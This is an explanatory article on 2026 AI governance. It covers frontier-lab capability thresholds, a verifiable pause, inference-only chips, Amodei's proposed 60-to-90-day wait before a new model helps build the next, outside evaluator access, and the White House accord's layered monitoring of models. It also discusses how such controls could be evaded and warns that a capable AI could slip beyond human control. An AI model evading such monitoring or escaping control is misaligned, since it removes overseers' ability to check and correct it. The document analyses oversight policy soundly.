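Leading developers have safety policies that call for stronger precautions once a model reaches a certain ability. Under OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework, a model's ability to improve AI is "High" if it helps each researcher as much as a very good mid-career engineer would, and "Critical" if it can fully automate AI research. One sign of the "Critical" level would be developing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024. OpenAI committed to halting further development at that level until it had specified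 adequate safeguards. Anthropic's 2025 policy set a threshold at the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher.

These thresholds depend on what a model can do, not on who chooses the research. A company could stay below the "Critical" level even if its managers approved an AI system's research agenda without reading it, and could cross that level even if its own researchers chose every project.

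The companies judge for themselves whether a model has crossed a threshold, and they can rewrite their policies, as both have done. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, gives such documents some legal force by requiring the largest developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, but each developer decides what its framework contains. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi notes that Anthropic wrote a separate framework for the law alongside its main safety policy, and doubts that legal reporting rules can prevent companies from complying only on paper.

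### A pause that everyone can check

In a June 2026 essay, Anthropic argued that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause the most advanced AI development. For a pause to work, several well-funded developers in more than one country would have to stop under the same conditions, and each would need a way to check that the others had stopped. They would also have to agree on what starts the pause, what ends it and who settles disputes. Anthropic expected to join if the other leading developers verifiably did so too.

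It would be hard to check whether everyone was complying with a pause. A training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo because the chips have many other uses, and anyone who secretly continued could take the lead. Countries have built verification systems for weapons, but those took decades. One company could pause alone immediately, though this would mostly change which company was in front.

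*Pacing the Frontier* asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately slowing automated AI research. It did not ask for a pause either. Its signatories include OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and an Anthropic co-founder, Jared Kaplan. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* uses "pacing" to mean controlling when AI above a given level of ability may appear in a country or worldwide. By December the US had moved to set up a channel with China for reporting AI incidents, which could help build trust but doesn't slow AI research.

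In October 2026 more than two dozen researchers proposed a way to make a pause easier to enforce. According to Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, manufacturers would stop making chips that can train leading models, perhaps for ten years. They would instead make "inference-only" chips, which can run existing models but are of no practical use for training new ones. Inspectors could then concentrate on a few large chip suppliers. Someone would still have to monitor the training chips already in data centres, and nobody could use the new chips to train a safer model. Nautilus reports that neither the US nor China has so far been willing to slow AI through regulation.

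### A speed limit on AI that builds AI

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) in September. He had thought a slowdown made little sense in 2023, because nobody could have learned much about controlling powerful AI from the models of that time. By 2026 he thought an extra year or two of research on current models could greatly reduce the risk. He was also worried that AI was speeding up its own development, and by the year's incidents. He proposed that:

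1. companies give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees;
2. companies and governments in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of development;
3. democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard compliance is to verify.

Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest AI developers endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Slowing down together is harder, partly because competition law restricts what rivals may agree on. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* reports that Amodei wants governments to help with talks between developers and to grant limited exemptions for cooperation on safety.

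Anthropic carried out the part about evaluators on its own. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had begun receiving employee-like access. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees got company computers, office space and internal tools. They can publish their findings without Anthropic's approval, apart from limited redactions. thezvi praises the commitment, which OpenAI matched, but thinks neither company has given evaluators everything "employee-like access" implies, because both have trade secrets to protect. Evaluators also can't block a research plan and can only tell the public about it.

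On 30 November Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a law that would go further. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* summarises the details. Developers of the most advanced models would have to assess a new model's risks when they began training it, when they began using it internally, and before they released it. Regulators could block any of these steps if the risk was unacceptable. They could also stop a model that passed a certain level of ability without a matching improvement in safety, although Amodei did not say what the levels should be.

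The law would also require a company to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop the next one, except for safety work. How much this would slow a company depends on how much the new model speeds up its work. The table uses the example of a project that would take 120 days with the old model. Staff could keep using that model during the wait.

| The new model makes the work | No wait | 14 days | 60 days | 90 days |
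|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times faster | 60 days | 67 days | 90 days | 105 days |
| 10 times faster | 12 days | 25 days | 66 days | 93 days |

A long wait therefore has the largest effect when AI is speeding up its own development the most, which is when people have the least time to examine each model. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, Anthropic has adopted a wait of only 14 days. In the faster case, a company with that wait could still finish in less than a month.

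A company might avoid the rule by making many small improvements, none of which produces a "much more capable" model. The exception for safety research could also cover a lot of work, since research that stops a model from making false statements makes it both safer and more useful. The old model could still choose the projects during the wait. The rule would help only if people used the wait to decide whether to trust a new model with the next round of research.

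Anthropic also postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) notes that smaller research projects continued, which will make up for some of the delay. On the same day, OpenAI's leaders proposed shared limits on how far AI systems may exceed human intelligence. Developers would have to prove their safeguards worked before going past each limit. The leaders warned that even a system with exactly the right goals might be beyond human control if people couldn't understand it.

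Critics attack these plans from both sides. Ya Libnan quotes David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, calling Amodei's plan "regulatory capture" because large companies can afford its costs and startups can't. Amodei's plan partly answers this complaint by applying the law only to developers of the most advanced models. But a startup that wanted to become one of those developers would still face the costs. If the costs kept new competitors out, fewer companies would control the most capable AI.

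Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports the opposite criticism from Representative Greg Casar, whose bill with Senator Bernie Sanders would ban AI too powerful for people to control. Amodei thinks a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, mainly because authoritarian states might then build such AI first. thezvi asks him to say whether he would want an indefinite pause if it included every relevant party. By early December, Congress had passed none of these proposals.

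### The White House accord

The main agreement between the companies and the US government is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed on 29 September 2026. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes its four layers. Each company monitors its models, has an internal team check that the monitoring works, brings in an outside auditor or evaluator, and has an independent committee of its board oversee all three. The accord is not a law, and it doesn't name a common auditor or a testing method.

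Officials and the companies set dates for some of these steps on 3 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The companies agreed to form the internal teams and hire the auditors by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. They also aim to hold the first committee meetings by then. The government's own unit for advanced AI, under the intelligence chief Jay Clayton, is tasked with keeping the US in the lead, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?*. It may therefore not press the companies to slow down.

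Like any board, the committees will struggle if they receive more reports than they can read. They could also satisfy the accord without asking who picks the company's projects, because the accord's controls cover what models do, such as entering computer systems without permission. An auditor could still check who proposed a sample of recent projects. METR's team at Anthropic has access broadly similar to that of the company's own risk assessors, so it could probably start doing this before any law requires it.
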